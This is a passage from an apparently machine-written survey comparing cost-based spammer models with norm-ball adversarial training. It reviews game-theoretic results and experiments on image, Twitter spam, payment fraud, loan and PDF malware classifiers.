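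The old filter therefore failed against an attacker who had a fixed limit on his changes, much like the attackers in later research on images. The adapted filter used both the limit and the costs inside the ball to work out which version of a message the spammer would choose.

### Changes that are either possible or impossible

Dalvi and colleagues also considered a game, in their Theorem 2.1, where changing message x into x′ either costs the spammer 1 or is impossible. If his gain is more than 1, his reachable set is the set of possible changes. A norm ball with a flat fee for any change within it is one example.

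The theorem states that this game always has a Nash equilibrium and that an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. The paper omits the proof for lack of space. With hundreds of features, there are far too many possible messages for the algorithm to be practical in a real filter.

The equilibrium can't always consist of fixed labels. Suppose, for example, that there are only two possible messages, A and B. Of 100 spam messages, 80 start as A and 20 as B. Of 90 legitimate messages, 20 are A and 70 are B. The spammer pays 1 to turn either message into the other and gains 5 from each spam that passes the filter. Letting a spam message through is as bad as blocking a legitimate one.

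| Filter's labels | Spammer's response | What the filter would then prefer |
|---|---|---|
| pass both | changes nothing | block A (80 spam, 20 legitimate) |
| block A, pass B | sends everything as B | block B (100 spam, 70 legitimate) |
| pass A, block B | sends everything as A | block A (100 spam, 20 legitimate) |
| block both | changes nothing | pass B (20 spam, 70 legitimate) |

None of the four filters is a best response to the spammer's best response, but there is an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. The filter always blocks A and blocks B 80% of the time. The spammer turns 50 of his 80 A messages into B. B is then equally common in spam and legitimate mail, so either label for it gives the filter the same expected payoff. Changing a message earns the spammer 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 0 on average, the same as leaving it alone.

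Every finite game has a randomized equilibrium of this kind, so when the set of messages is finite, the theorem's main contribution is the claim that an algorithm can find one fairly fast.

### When the two problems have the same solution

A designer who trains against a norm ball looks for the filter that does best when each spam message becomes the worst version inside its ball. A designer in the spam game looks for the filter that does best after the spammer has responded to his costs. These two designers count exactly the same mistakes for every possible filter, and so choose the same one, if all of the following hold:

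- The filter commits first, and the spammer sees it before he moves.
- Every spam message brings the same gain.
- Only spam changes.
- The designer's loss depends on the label alone, and not on how confident the filter was.
- The designer doesn't care how much the spammer spends.

Under these conditions, a legitimate message counts as a mistake if the filter blocks it, and a spam message counts as one if the filter passes any version in its reachable set. The cost function affects the total only by determining that set, so two cost functions with the same reachable sets lead to the same filter. This holds even if the two kinds of mistake carry different penalties.

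Sundaram and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for learning, using the VC-dimension, a standard measure of how many examples a learner needs. In their version, all senders, good and bad, want the wrong label and value it equally, at r. If the permitted changes are exactly those that cost at most r, the cost-based problem and the problem with a fixed region of permitted changes have the same VC-dimension.

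### What happens when gains differ

Suppose one spammer gains 5 from each message that passes the filter and another gains 50, and both pay 10 per unit of change. The first can move a message by up to 0.5 units without losing money, and the second by up to 5. If a spam message lies 3 units from the filter's boundary, getting it through costs 30. The filter still catches it when the first spammer sends it, because changing it would cost him more than he gains, but the second spammer changes it and makes a profit of 20.

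No single radius suits both. Training with a radius of 0.5 leaves the classifier open to the more profitable spam, while training with a radius of 5 guards against changes the first spammer would never make, and probably blocks more legitimate mail as a result. Kireev and colleagues therefore give each example its own radius, and report that treating all examples as equally valuable can weaken a classifier against attackers who care about profit.

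Differing gains can also make learning arbitrarily harder than it is with any one ball. For any number n, Sundaram and colleagues constructed a set of classifiers whose VC-dimension is 1 with a ball of any one radius but n when the gains differ.

Linear filters, including naive Bayes, avoid this problem if the same norm determines the cost of changes for every message. Their VC-dimension is then the number of features plus one, however much the gains vary. But if the costs depend on the message, the VC-dimension can be infinite with only two features. Such costs are plausible for spam, since deleting "refinance" costs a mortgage seller more than it costs a pharmacist.

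### Who changes the messages, and in which direction

Legitimate senders do not change their messages in the 2004 game, but in the strategic classification of Hardt and colleagues they too may alter them, at a cost, to get through the filter. The usual form of adversarial training instead pushes every example towards the wrong label, which amounts to assuming that someone wants legitimate mail blocked.

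Suppose the permitted change is 1 unit and a legitimate message lies 0.3 units from the boundary.

| Model | The message starts on the passing side | The message starts on the blocked side |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 game | passes | blocked |
| strategic classification | passes | sender pays to cross, and it passes |
| usual adversarial training | attacker pushes it across, and it is blocked | blocked |

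All three models can use the same norm ball and still differ in what counts as a filter's mistake. Ordinary adversarial training on spam leaves a margin on both sides of the boundary, although only the spam side needs one.

Which outcome each sender wants also affects how hard it is to find a good classifier. Sundaram and colleagues studied cases in which some linear classifier makes no mistakes even after every sender has responded to it. Finding such a classifier takes polynomial time if the same norm determines the cost of every change and every bad sender wants to be accepted at least as much as any good sender does. Without the second condition, finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training examples is NP-hard, even when the cost is the squared L2 distance.

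### Scores instead of labels

Training programs usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Most don't use the number of mistakes, because it doesn't show which way to adjust the classifier. An attacker who wants to raise the cross-entropy loss behaves differently from a spammer.

Suppose the threshold is at log-odds of 0 and either attacker can lower a spam message's log-odds by up to 1.

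| Original log-odds | Spammer who wants to pass | Loss | Attacker who maximises the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | leaves it at 3.0 | 0.05 | lowers it to 2.0 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | lowers it to 0 | 0.69 | lowers it to −0.6 | 1.04 |
| −0.5 | leaves it at −0.5 | 0.97 | lowers it to −1.5 | 1.70 |

The spammer changes only the middle message, and only as far as he needs to. The other attacker moves all three as far as he can, including one that can't pass and one that would pass unchanged. Training a classifier against him prepares it for versions that no paying spammer would send, though the two attackers still get the same messages past any given filter.

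### Why the order of moves matters

Once the filter is fixed, it makes the same number of mistakes whichever version of a message the spammer picks from those that get past it. His choice matters a great deal when the filter responds to his disguises, as the adapted filter does.

In the eight-version example, raising the price of change c from 2.0 to 2.5 makes the spammer switch from making change c to making changes a and b together. He can still afford all eight versions, so his reachable set stays the same, but the best response to his disguise is different. A designer who knows only the reachable set therefore can't build the adapted filter.

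### Counting what the attacker spends

A filter's designer might care about the spammer's profit as well as the number of messages that get through. A spammer who makes little profit may give up, and a filter can reduce his profit by making every disguise expensive, even if the disguises still work.

Suppose the spammer gains 1 for each message that passes the filter and pays 1 per unit of change, so the radius is 1. Two spam messages lie 0.2 and 0.9 units from the boundary. The spammer can get both through, so a designer who counts mistakes records 2, but the spammer's total profit is only (1 − 0.2) + (1 − 0.9) = 0.9.

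The two ways of counting can rank filters differently. Suppose a second filter leaves one message 0.2 units from the boundary and the other 1.5 units from it. Only the first gets through, and the spammer makes 0.8. A third filter leaves both messages 0.9 units from the boundary. Both get through, but the spammer makes only 0.2. A designer who counts mistakes prefers the second filter, and one who wants to make spam unprofitable prefers the third.

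Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, subtract the attacker's costs in this way. One family of costs that they consider is (distance / ε) raised to a power q greater than 1. (They write p for this power, which has nothing to do with the p in Lp.) With a gain of 1, the reachable set is the same ball for every q, apart from its edge, but the attacker's spending changes:

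| Power q | Profit from the message at 0.2 | Profit from the message at 0.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain distance) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

As q grows, the cost of a change approaches zero inside the ball and infinity outside it. The limit is the 0–infinity cost, except at a distance of exactly epsilon, where the cost is always 1. At that limit the attacker spends nothing inside the ball, and the total equals the number of mistakes.

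### The 0–infinity cost in optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as cheaply as possible, as if moving heaps of sand. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, use it to write adversarial training as a game with prices:

min over classifiers, max over altered data, of [expected loss − cost of the alteration]

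The attacker chooses a new distribution of inputs. His cost is the minimum total cost of rearranging the original data into that distribution, and he can't change an example's true label. If changing each input costs either zero or infinity, the total cost is also either zero or infinity.

They argue informally that this game reduces to ordinary adversarial training. An attacker who avoids an infinite cost can move each input only within its own ball, so he can't raise the loss above the worst case for each input separately. He can reach that worst case at zero cost by moving every input to the worst point in its ball.

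With continuous features, the worst loss inside each ball, as a function of the original input, may be so irregular that its average isn't mathematically defined. This can't happen with a finite set of messages. Kim and Kwon, relying on earlier proofs, state that the game with modification costs and the norm-ball problem have the same value and share a best classifier. In this literature, the norm ball is explicitly one choice of cost among many.

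Kim and Kwon nevertheless call the 0–infinity cost "too singular", because a tiny movement of the data can change the result completely. In their example, three equally common classes each consist of a single point, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The attacker can move any of them by an L1 distance of up to 1. Each point is exactly 1 away from (0, 0), so he moves them all there. The classifier can then only guess, and it is wrong two thirds of the time.

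If the third point shifts slightly, from (−1, 0) to (−1 − 1/n, 0), it can no longer reach (0, 0) or any other point that the first two can reach. The attacker can still make the first two classes indistinguishable from each other, but the best classifier is wrong only one third of the time. The error stays at one third however small the shift becomes, then jumps to two thirds when the shift is zero.

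Such jumps make it hard to estimate a classifier's robustness from a sample, since a sample is always slightly off. Kim and Kwon proved that for smoother costs, if a certain optimum is unique, the estimate's random error follows a bell curve and is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

A price per unit of change wouldn't remove the jumps on its own. In the 2004 game, a spam message gets through if its cheapest disguise costs 19.99 but not if it costs 20.01. That difference changes the filter's count of mistakes by one, while the spammer's profit only falls from 0.01 to zero. Kim and Kwon's smoother costs help because their game also subtracts what the attacker spends.

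### Every motive within a fixed range

A norm ball can also appear in a model without costs. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) describes what an attacker wants with a table of utilities between 0 and 1, one for each combination of true label and predicted label. The attacker picks the change that gives him the highest utility within a fixed range, such as a norm ball.

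The attacker in adversarial training gets 1 for every wrong label, so he tries to cause as many mistakes as possible. An attacker with any other utility table chooses from the same range of changes, so he can't cause more. Ehrenberg and colleagues conclude that adversarial training prepares a classifier for the worst of all possible utility tables.

They consider this too cautious when the designer knows something about the attacker's motives. Someone who wants to disrupt traffic gains more from turning a stop sign into a yield sign than from turning "no left turn" into "right turn only". Preparing for every motive can lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. One adversarially trained image classifier got 79.8% of unaltered images right, compared with 93.1% after ordinary training. But a designer who rules out a motive the attacker has may leave the classifier vulnerable to him.

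The argument covers fewer cases when there are only two labels. Leaving aside any utility from correct labels, an attacker can want spam to pass, legitimate mail to be blocked, both or neither. In the 2004 game he wants only spam to pass, while ordinary adversarial training also guards against attempts to get legitimate mail blocked.

The argument also holds the range of changes fixed, so it applies only in part to the cost model, where the range depends on the spammer's gain. A spammer who earns ten times as much per message has the same goal as before, but his ball is ten times as wide. A table of utilities between 0 and 1 leaves this difference out. Adversarial training therefore covers every goal the attacker might have, but not every size of gain.

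### Is "degenerate" the right word?

The norm ball is a degenerate case of the cost model, because the cost of a disguise, which normally varies, is zero everywhere inside the ball and infinite outside it. All disguises inside the ball therefore tie for cheapest, and the adapted filter has no basis for predicting which one the spammer will send.

The cost doesn't have to be so extreme to produce a ball. Ordinary values, such as a price of 2 per unit and a gain of 10, also produce one. If the five conditions hold, the designer can safely ignore the prices once she has worked out the radius, but otherwise she may be solving the wrong problem.

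The attacker's set of possible changes is accurately called a "special case", and the price list is accurately called "degenerate" because each change has a price of either 0 or infinity. Neither term describes adversarial training as a whole well, because such training usually also alters the legitimate examples and uses a loss that depends on the score.

### What the ball leaves out

A norm treats an increase and a decrease of the same size alike, which suits few real attackers. Suppose a spammer's gain is 5, adding a word costs him 0.1, and deleting the link to his shop costs 15. He can add up to 49 words at a profit but can't afford to delete the link. An L0 ball that covers his 49 additions also includes every version with up to 49 deletions, including an empty email if the message is short. A filter trained on this ball would have to treat blank messages as possible spam, although no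 spammer earns anything from them.

Weights correct part of this problem. Nelson and colleagues gave each feature its own weight in the distance, with zero weight for features the attacker doesn't care about and infinite weight for those he must keep. An infinite weight on the link would exclude versions without it from the ball. But when features are word counts, ordinary weights, like Lowd and Meek's linear cost, can't assign different costs to adding a word and removing it.

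Kireev and colleagues raise a further problem with features that aren't numbers, such as the device that sent a payment in fraud detection. There is no natural distance between an Android phone and an iPhone, but a fraudster knows what it costs him to switch. They also point out that a cost can be measured in dollars and so compared with what the attack would earn.

### What the ball gives in return

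Unlike the adapted filter, a filter that blocks every version in the reachable set doesn't depend on the spammer's skill. It catches him whether he chooses the cheapest disguise, chooses a needlessly expensive one or sends the original unchanged.

In the eight-version example, blocking everything led to 135 mistakes whatever the spammer did, while the adapted filter led to either 37 or 229, depending on his next move. Which is better depends on how sure the designer is of that move.

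The protection covers only changes inside the ball. A spammer who miscalculates and spends 25 to gain 20 may get through, because the designer assumed nobody would spend more than he stood to gain.

Using a ball also requires less exact information than the adapted filter does. Kireev and colleagues note that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, since a classifier that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. If the designer believes that changing a word costs the spammer at least 0.5 and that he gains at most 20, she can prepare for up to 39 changes. If the true price is 1, she has been too cautious and probably blocks more legitimate mail than she needs to, but her filter still catches every disguise the spammer can afford. As Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's example showed, such caution can backfire if legitimate senders must also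 pay to get through.

The designer still needs a basis for choosing those bounds. Kireev and colleagues observe that choosing an acceptable distance takes knowledge of the application, just as choosing costs does. Image researchers can often set epsilon by asking how much a picture can change before people notice. A spammer doesn't mind if people notice his changes, as long as they still buy, so a defensible epsilon for spam has to come from an estimate of his gain and what his changes cost him.

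## Do classifiers trained against priced attacks hold up better than those trained against norm balls?

Knowing an attacker's motives or prices can make a classifier more accurate, harder to evade, or both. But the gains are uneven, and a wrong guess can leave the classifier worse off than ordinary adversarial training would. The main experiments appeared between 2017 and 2024, so their results reflect the classifiers and attacks of those years. In most of them, the simulated attacker had exactly the prices or motives used in training. These tests therefore measure how much a designer would gain from knowing the attacker's prices or motives, but not whether she could learn them.

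### Training against a known motive

The attackers in Ehrenberg and colleagues' experiments differed only in their goals. Each could change every colour value in an image by at most 8 of 255 levels, so the allowed changes formed an L-infinity ball. The main dataset was CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle.

The adversarially trained network from the previous section got 45.5% of these photographs right against an attacker who profits from any mistake. Many attackers would want a specific mistake. When each class had only one profitable wrong label, so that an attacker might gain from turning a dog into a cat but not into a truck, the same network got 69.9% right on average, ranging from 59.8% to 77.3% depending on which wrong labels were profitable.

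Ehrenberg and colleagues trained new networks against attackers who each wanted a known label. They altered each training image towards that label, to avoid guarding against changes the attacker would never make.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacker with one known target per class | Attacker who profits from any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.1% | 0% | 0% |
| adversarial | 79.8% | 68.6% | 45.5% |
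| against the known targets | 90.6% | 76.6% | 30.2% |

(The 68.6% differs slightly from the 69.9% above because it comes from a random sample of one-target attackers.)

Knowing the attacker's targets added 8 points under attack and almost 11 points on unaltered images. The average gain was about 6 points against the strongest one-target attackers and up to 10 against the weakest, who mostly wanted difficult changes, such as getting a dog labeled as a truck. The gain fell to about 3 points when most wrong labels benefited the attacker.

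On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the network trained against known targets got 76.4% of images right under attack, compared with 50.5% after adversarial training. This gain is much larger, but the same network got only 53.9% of unaltered images right, so the attack made it more accurate. The network had probably learned to infer the class from the alteration. If every class has one fixed target, a push towards "tractor" reveals that the image belongs to a class whose target is "tractor". An attacker who noticed this could change his method, so the 26-point gain is weak evidence of real protection.

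A designer may know only roughly what the attacker wants. Ehrenberg and colleagues also trained networks for this case, some against every attacker who wants mistakes within a type, such as a dog labelled as a cat, and others against every attacker who wants mistakes across types, such as a dog labelled as a truck. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack from 49.6% to 52.5% against the first group of attackers and from 67.4% to 73.4% against the second.

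On a collection of German road signs, the gains were 9.5 and 6.1 points. Some of this came from batch size. The networks trained against known types of mistake used batches of 32 images and the adversarially trained ones used 64, because each method worked best at that size. When both used 64, the gains were 1.6 and 5.4 points.

### Training against known prices

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, changed the attacker's costs instead of his motives. Their main test was detecting Twitter posts that link to malware, scams or phishing pages. The classifier was a set of decision trees, each sorting posts by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold.

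They used 25 features and judged how expensive each would be for a spammer to raise and to lower. Adding another domain name to the chain of redirections costs him almost nothing. Spreading the final page over more servers is expensive, because he has to rent them from hosts that ignore complaints. They then converted each price category into a limit on how far the spammer could move a feature. In one setting, he could move it by 12% of its range if the change was nearly free, 6% if cheap, 3% if moderately expensive and not at all if expensive.

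These distances affect the trees' thresholds. Suppose the training program tests a threshold of 0.50 on a feature that the spammer can raise by 0.12 and lower by 0.03. He could push any post between 0.38 and 0.53 across it. The program assigns each of these posts to whichever side makes the split worse, and then chooses the threshold that scores best with posts assigned this way. With an L-infinity ball, the distance would be the same in both directions and for every feature.

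Chen and colleagues tested the trees with an exact search for the lowest-cost successful evasion, the equivalent of the 2004 spammer's minimum-cost camouflage. In the table, moving a feature across its whole range costs 1 if the change is nearly free, 2 if it is low-cost and 4 if it is medium-cost. High-cost changes are treated as impossible.

| Training | Accuracy | Legitimate posts blocked | Average cost of the cheapest evasion |
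|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| norm ball, 3% of the range | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| norm ball, 5% | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 |
| norm ball, 10% | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| prices: 9%, 6%, 3%, 3% | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |
| prices: 12%, 6%, 3%, 0% | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| prices: 16%, 16%, 8%, 0% | 94.5% | 5.9% | 0.109 |

Chen and colleagues' main result is that training with prices made evasion 10.6 times as expensive as it was after ordinary training. By the same measure, training with the largest norm ball made it 15.6 times as expensive, though with much lower accuracy. At an accuracy of about 96.5%, the trees trained with prices cost a third more to evade than those trained with a norm ball, but at 94.5% the trees trained with a norm ball cost more. The trees trained with the 5% and 10% balls were harder to evade than all 19 versions trained with prices, under all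 four price lists they tried.

So training against priced attacks helped a designer who could give up only a little accuracy, and even this advantage may come from a newer training algorithm rather than from the prices. The trees trained against norm balls used an older algorithm from another group. When Chen and colleagues used both algorithms with a norm ball on four standard datasets, an attacker had to move inputs 25% further, on average, to evade the trees from the new one, which is close to the one-third advantage on Twitter. The Twitter comparison has no trees trained with the new algorithm and a norm ball, so it can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the prices.

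The results also varied erratically with the size of the permitted changes. Training against a spammer with a larger budget often made evasion cheaper, when it should have made it more expensive. When Chen and colleagues increased the first distance from 12% to 32% and the others in proportion, the cost of the cheapest evasion fell from 0.106 to 0.034. A designer who knows which changes are expensive therefore still has to find the right distances by trial and error.

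Kireev and colleagues set dollar prices on changes to the examples in two datasets, one of about 600,000 card payments, some of them fraudulent, and one of 300,000 home loan applications. The attacker gained the amount of the payment or the loan. Their version of adversarial training pulls an altered example back whenever its changes cost more than a set budget. Features can have different prices, and raising a number can cost more than lowering it, so the permitted region is a lopsided L1 ball.

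One study compared using the same attack budget for every example with using a budget based on profit, which is the attacker's gain minus the least he wants to make. If he wants to make at least $200, he can spend up to $300 disguising a fraudulent payment of $500. A payment of $150 isn't worth disguising, so training leaves it unchanged.

These defences had to beat a simple alternative, which is to delete every feature that the attacker can change. This leaves him nothing to alter, but the classifier loses information. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on payments and from 68.0% to 55.6% on loans. In a third dataset, of Twitter bots, it fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so Kireev and colleagues didn't test any other defence there. A designer doesn't need a cost model when the changeable features add so little accuracy.

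When a neural network for payments had no defence, the attacker could disguise nearly every payment and made an average profit of $125. Training with the correct budget stopped him from profiting unless he spent more than that budget. Training with the correct profit requirement stopped him on payments unless he accepted less profit than the designer had assumed.

On loans, the training reduced the attacker's success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy, even with a very generous profit requirement of $1 million. With that requirement, the training program alters only applications for more than $1 million.

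Kireev and colleagues compared priced defences with each other and with no defence, but not with a classifier trained against a plain norm ball. Their test attacker paid the prices that the designer had assumed. The results are strong evidence that knowing the prices can help, but they don't show whether it helps more than a well-chosen norm ball would.

### When the designer guesses wrong

In some of the same experiments, Kireev and colleagues trained classifiers against attackers with a fixed budget, then tested them against attackers who sought profit. On payments, these classifiers resisted attack better than undefended ones, but training for a $30 budget lowered accuracy so much that deleting the features the attacker could change was the better choice. On loans, training with a fixed budget helped little, and with a $4,000 budget it raised the attacker's profit.

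Training against profit-seekers and then facing attackers with a fixed budget did less harm than the reverse. The classifiers still resisted these attackers better than undefended classifiers did. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend training against profit-seekers when the designer doesn't know which kind of attacker she faces.

Another experiment let the attacker increase his gain by raising the amount of a payment, at a cost of $1 per extra dollar. The classifiers, which had been trained on fixed amounts, still did better than undefended ones, but stricter training no longer reliably reduced successful attacks.

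Ehrenberg and colleagues measured how much a wrong guess about the attacker's motives hurts a classifier. The next table again uses CIFAR-10, but with a different network, and shows the share of images the network classified correctly under attack.

| Network trained against | Attacker wants mistakes across types | Attacker wants mistakes within a type |
|---|---|---|
| mistakes across types | 69.8% | 23.8% |
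| mistakes within a type | 48.5% | 50.9% |
| any mistake (adversarial training) | 56.8% | 46.4% |

A designer who correctly expects mistakes across types gains 13 points of accuracy under attack over adversarial training, but she loses 22.6 if she is wrong. She has to be at least 63% sure to come out ahead on average. For mistakes within a type, she gains 4.5 points or loses 8.3, and the break-even point is 65%. Both specialised networks were also more accurate on unaltered images, at 80.3% and 72.2% compared with 67.7% for adversarial training, so a designer who expects few attacks could accept less certainty.

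She can also hedge by training against the expected motive part of the time and a random other motive the rest. More hedging reduced both the gain from a correct guess and the loss from a wrong one. Against the one-target attacker who was hardest to resist, a correct guess still beat adversarial training when 80% of the training went to other motives. But against the worst attacker, even complete hedging, with every one-target motive equally likely, gave less protection than adversarial training.

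### Attacks that have to work on a real file

In all the experiments so far, the attacker edits a list of feature values. Someone who hides malware in a PDF has to edit the file itself, and the malware still has to run afterwards, so some combinations of feature values may not correspond to any working file. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, asked whether training a detector against an attacker who edits feature values protects it against one who edits actual files.

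Their simple attacker starts from a malicious file's features, x_M, and looks for features x that minimise

f(x) + λ · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x_M,ᵢ)²

Here f(x) is the detector's score, which is higher for files that look more malicious, and λ is the price the attacker pays for a change, though this price is the same for every feature.

The real attack was EvadeML, a program that randomly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It opens each new version in a sandbox, an isolated computer system, to check that the malware still works. It keeps the versions that the detector scores as least malicious and repeats the process for up to 20 generations.

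Tong and colleagues improved each detector by running an attack on it, adding the successful disguises to the training data, and repeating. They did this once with the simple attacker and once with EvadeML. The table shows how many of 100 new malicious files EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

| Detector | What it measures | Before retraining | Retrained with the simple attacker | Retrained with EvadeML |
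|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 features of the file's structure | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost | 961 features of the file's structure | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 135 features of its content and metadata | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | the same 135, recorded as zero or not zero | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Retraining against the simple attacker was good enough for the detectors that look at content, since the difference between 100 and 96 is only four files. For the detectors that look at structure, about a third of the files still got through, and retraining with EvadeML protected them much better. Reducing the price λ to a tenth, which lets the simple attacker make larger changes, made SL2013 only slightly more robust and noticeably worse on ordinary files.

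The choice of features mattered as much as the training. Recording PDFRate's features as yes-or-no values made it fully resistant to EvadeML without retraining, which surprised Tong and colleagues.

Tong and colleagues traced the failure of retraining for structure-based detectors to changes that the simple attacker can make and a real one can't. For example, a malicious PDF may need a script that runs when someone opens the file, and removing the script makes the file harmless. They call a feature "conserved" if changing it on its own would break the attack. When they forbade the simple attacker to change conserved features, retraining against him became effective for the structure-based detectors too.

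In the 2004 model, a conserved feature would have an infinite change cost. The designer had to get only these few costs right and could leave the others equal. This result is also better evidence than the tests on payments and Twitter posts, because EvadeML uses no change costs and was not built from the designer's assumptions.

Ordinary statistics can't identify conserved features. A missing author name may be a strong sign of malware, but only because attackers don't bother to fill it in, and they could do so at once. Some conserved features, such as the list of pages, also occur in harmless files and are little help in telling whether a file is dangerous.

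Results are also mixed beyond PDF files. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared unrealistic alterations, which take little computation to generate, with realistic attacks in text classification, botnet detection and malware classification. It concludes that training on the unrealistic alterations can protect against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions.

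Retraining with EvadeML gave the best results against EvadeML, but those detectors held up poorly when Tong and colleagues tried other attacks. One attack copied features from harmless files, another put malicious code inside a harmless file, and a third disguised the names of important objects by writing them in hexadecimal. Detectors trained against the simple attacker, with conserved features fixed, held up well against all the attacks, including ones that could get round the conserved features. A designer who knows one attack exactly may therefore be less prepared than one who knows roughly what any attacker must preserve.

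### Where a designer could get the prices

The dollar prices in Kireev and colleagues' work vary in quality. The prices of a stolen payment card (about $20) and a SIM card ($10) come from online black markets. The prices for disguising a device (10 cents) and getting a new email address (20 cents) are estimates of effort. They assumed $1,000 for a forged diploma and $10,000 for improving a credit score by sharing someone else's account, both "for the sake of an example". They say the main limitation of their defences is that the designer has to estimate the attacker's prices, his budget and what each success is worth to him.

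Accurate prices may hardly matter for loans. The average profit from an attack on an undefended classifier was between $400,000 and $600,000, so doubling the price of a forged diploma would change almost nothing. The attacker's gain matters far more, and the designer can see it in the application. For payments, a $20 card can use up the whole gain from a small fraud, so a pricing error of the same proportion would affect which attacks are worth making.

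Chen and colleagues needed less information, only a ranking of changes from nearly free to expensive, which someone who knows the business can make without exact prices. But they never checked the ranking against what spammers pay, and the spammer in their test used the same ranking.

Past attacks can reveal what an attacker wants. Ehrenberg and colleagues simulated attackers with one target label per class and tried to work out the targets afterwards. When an attack had fooled an undefended network, the wrong label always matched the target. An adversarially trained network resisted many attacks and made unrelated mistakes, so the wrong label matched the target only 54.2% of the time. They still identified 90% of the targets by taking the most common mistake for each class. With access to the alteration itself, they identified every target.

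A spam filter can't easily use that last method because it sees only the message that arrives, not the spammer's original. Even a perfect record of what attackers wanted would not show how much they paid to change their messages.

Conserved features are easier to identify than the costs of an attacker's changes. Tong and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds these features automatically, and running a changed file in a sandbox can show whether it still does harm. The closest equivalent in spam is the link or phone number that a sale depends on, which a designer can identify without knowing what each change costs the spammer.
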